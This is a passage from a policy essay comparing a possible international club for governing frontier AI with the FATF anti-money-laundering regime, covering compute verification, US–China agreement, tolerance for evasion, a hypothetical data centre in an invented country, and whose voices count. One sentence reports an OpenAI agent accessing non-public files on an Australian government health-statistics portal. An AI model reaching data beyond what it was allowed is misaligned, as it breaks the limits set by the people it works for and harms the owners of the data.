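The shortage of measuring instruments matters less if the government cooperates with assessors. FATF assessors check whether a country's own authorities can monitor payments, rather than monitoring payments themselves. AI assessors could similarly rely on a national regulator, which can enter a data centre and read its records. On-chip meters are most necessary where the government itself might be hiding information. The FATF has no good method for that case either, and relies on foreign banks to become wary of dealing with the country.

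### China and the United States

Financial clubs have depended heavily on US support. An AI club would also need China's support, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are close to the frontier. Hassabis wants his tests to cover their models but does not explain how an American body would make these developers comply.

China belongs to the FATF and the Basel Committee, both of which it joined long after the existing members had written the main rules. For AI, it has instead proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a largely Chinese group of experts, cites that proposal and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It also criticises export controls and technological blockades as zero-sum. The group therefore objects to the chip restrictions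 that Belfield would turn into the club's main incentive.

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, which is far short of a common standard. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that on 26 November Bailey was still calling for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release.

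The United States has not settled on a domestic standard. Its federal process is voluntary, while California and the EU have binding laws. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the "Paris call" of November 2026, which commits signatories to common technical standards and signatory companies to some independent testing. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the US or Chinese governments. Without those two governments, the declaration is about as weak as the FATF would have been without the US and UK, which govern the financial centers of New York and London.

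### How much evasion the rules could survive

The FATF's system can work despite a lot of evasion because each laundered dollar does limited harm. But publishing a dangerous model's weights even once makes the model permanently available to everyone.

Suppose ten developers outside the club each have a 5% chance every year of publishing a model that can do serious harm. The chance that at least one does so within five years is:

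1 − (1 − 0.05)^(10 × 5) = 92%

| Yearly chance per developer | Chance of at least one release in five years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 22% |

Halving money laundering would be a great success for a financial regime, but an AI regime that halved the yearly risk of a harmful release would probably still fail within five years. The risk would have to fall tenfold for the regime to have a good chance of success. The probabilities behind this comparison are invented, and they assume that one release is enough to do the harm.

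For some dangers that assumption is too strict. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a year's delay gives banks and hospitals time to fix the flaws in theirs. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block the users responsible, so a few who slip through do limited harm. Rules with gaps work fairly well in these cases, but very badly for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

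### A data centre in Tarova

Suppose the United States, the EU, Japan and a few others form a club like the one Trager's group proposed. Tarova, the invented country from the FATF example, is not a member. Its cheap hydropower has attracted a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips.

| Stage | Works if | Breaks if |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Tarova needs the members' chips | Another country sells it good ones |
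| Evaluation | The regulator is honest and can enter the building | The government is running secret projects itself |
| Listing | Members have made their own firms liable | Chip sellers and cloud providers lose nothing by ignoring the list |
| Cut-off | A member's company runs the data centre | A local company owns the chips |
| Reform | The data centre's owner lobbies the government | The owner can manage with the chips it has |

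In the evaluation, assessors ask whether anyone has trained large models without reporting it. Say the data centre runs 1,000 big computing jobs a year, of which 20 are unreported training runs, and the sorting software is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It flags 19 of the 20 runs and, by mistake, 49 of the other 980 jobs:

19 + 49 = 68 flags, of which 72% are false alarms

A regulator with inspectors and legal powers could investigate 68 cases a year, but foreign assessors on a two-week visit would have to judge its work from a sample of its files.

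If the results are bad, the club lists Tarova, and the effect then depends on who owns the chips. An American cloud company could shut the data centre within days of an order from Washington. A Tarovan company would lose access to new chips and probably some technical support, but could keep using its old chips.

Suppose Tarova's 100,000 chips can train a frontier model in 90 days at the time of the cut-off. If the computation used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, the newest models will need 16 times as much two years later, and training one on these chips would take 1,440 days, or nearly four years. But the cost of training a model of a given ability also falls about tenfold every two years, according to an estimate that Ho and colleagues cite. Some of that fall comes from newer chips, which Tarova can't buy, and some from better methods, which spread freely. If better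 methods account for a threefold fall, the same chips could by then train the original model in 30 days. The cut-off would keep Tarova from training the newest models, but Tarova could still train the kind of model it was listed for, and in less time than before.

Pressure for reform may work better than the cut-off itself. A data centre with ageing chips loses customers, so its owner has as strong a reason to lobby Tarova's ministers as a banker who has lost a correspondent account. That pressure would fade if China offered comparable chips without conditions.

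### Who gets a say

The FATF's members justified pressuring non-members by arguing that lax rules abroad harmed members. In AI, much of the harm so far has come from companies in the likely member countries and affected outsiders. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health-statistics portal. A review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, but the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. Australia has no leading AI developer, and its first demand is for rules that bind companies in a country that does.

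On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. The companies' plans give such governments little say. South Africa's TechCentral points out that Hassabis's board would draw on industry, the US government and the open-source community, and that no African government would have a say in which models reach its market. Wheeler warns that a process confined to the companies solves the companies' problems while letting governments appear to be acting. Even the Paris call has more companies than governments among its first signatories.

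The FSB has a better, though limited, arrangement. It has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through six regional groups, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The UN General Assembly, where every state has a seat, will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Assembly can gather support for standards, but it is not yet settled who would enforce them.

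Outsiders might still prefer a club to what they have now. By Anthropic's account, the negotiations that ended the June shutdown had no rules, protocol or playbook. A club that published its criteria and heard a country's defence before cutting it off would at least be predictable. But the United States would keep its export controls, which the R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls "a standing policy tool" usable against any company or model that becomes inconvenient, so a country could pass the club's evaluation and still lose access. Something similar happened to the UAE when FinCEN proposed action against foreign banks' branches there after the FATF had taken the country off its grey list.

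### What governments could build and what they could not

| Condition | What governments could build | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Controls on chips and rented computing | Chips already sold, weights already published |
| Liable firms | Duties on cloud providers and chip sellers, with fines | Little, although fines will cost some honest customers their service |
| Measurable standard | Grades for regulators now, tests of models after more research | New abilities may appear before anyone has a test for them |
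| Visible compliance | Inspection powers now, on-chip meters in the 2030s | Electricity use alone does not reveal what chips compute |
| Agreement | A deal between the United States and China | Nothing technical stands in the way |
| Tolerance for evasion | Faster repair of software flaws, closer watch on users | Copies of a model are free and permanent |

The concentration of chip-making, listed in the table, may not last. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies dominate is narrowing, and that it may be about as long as the time needed to develop and spread the meters. If governments wait for the meters before making cloud providers and chip sellers liable, the meters may be ready just as outsiders stop needing the members' chips. Liability needs only legislation, and the main suppliers are still few enough for a handful of governments to write it together.
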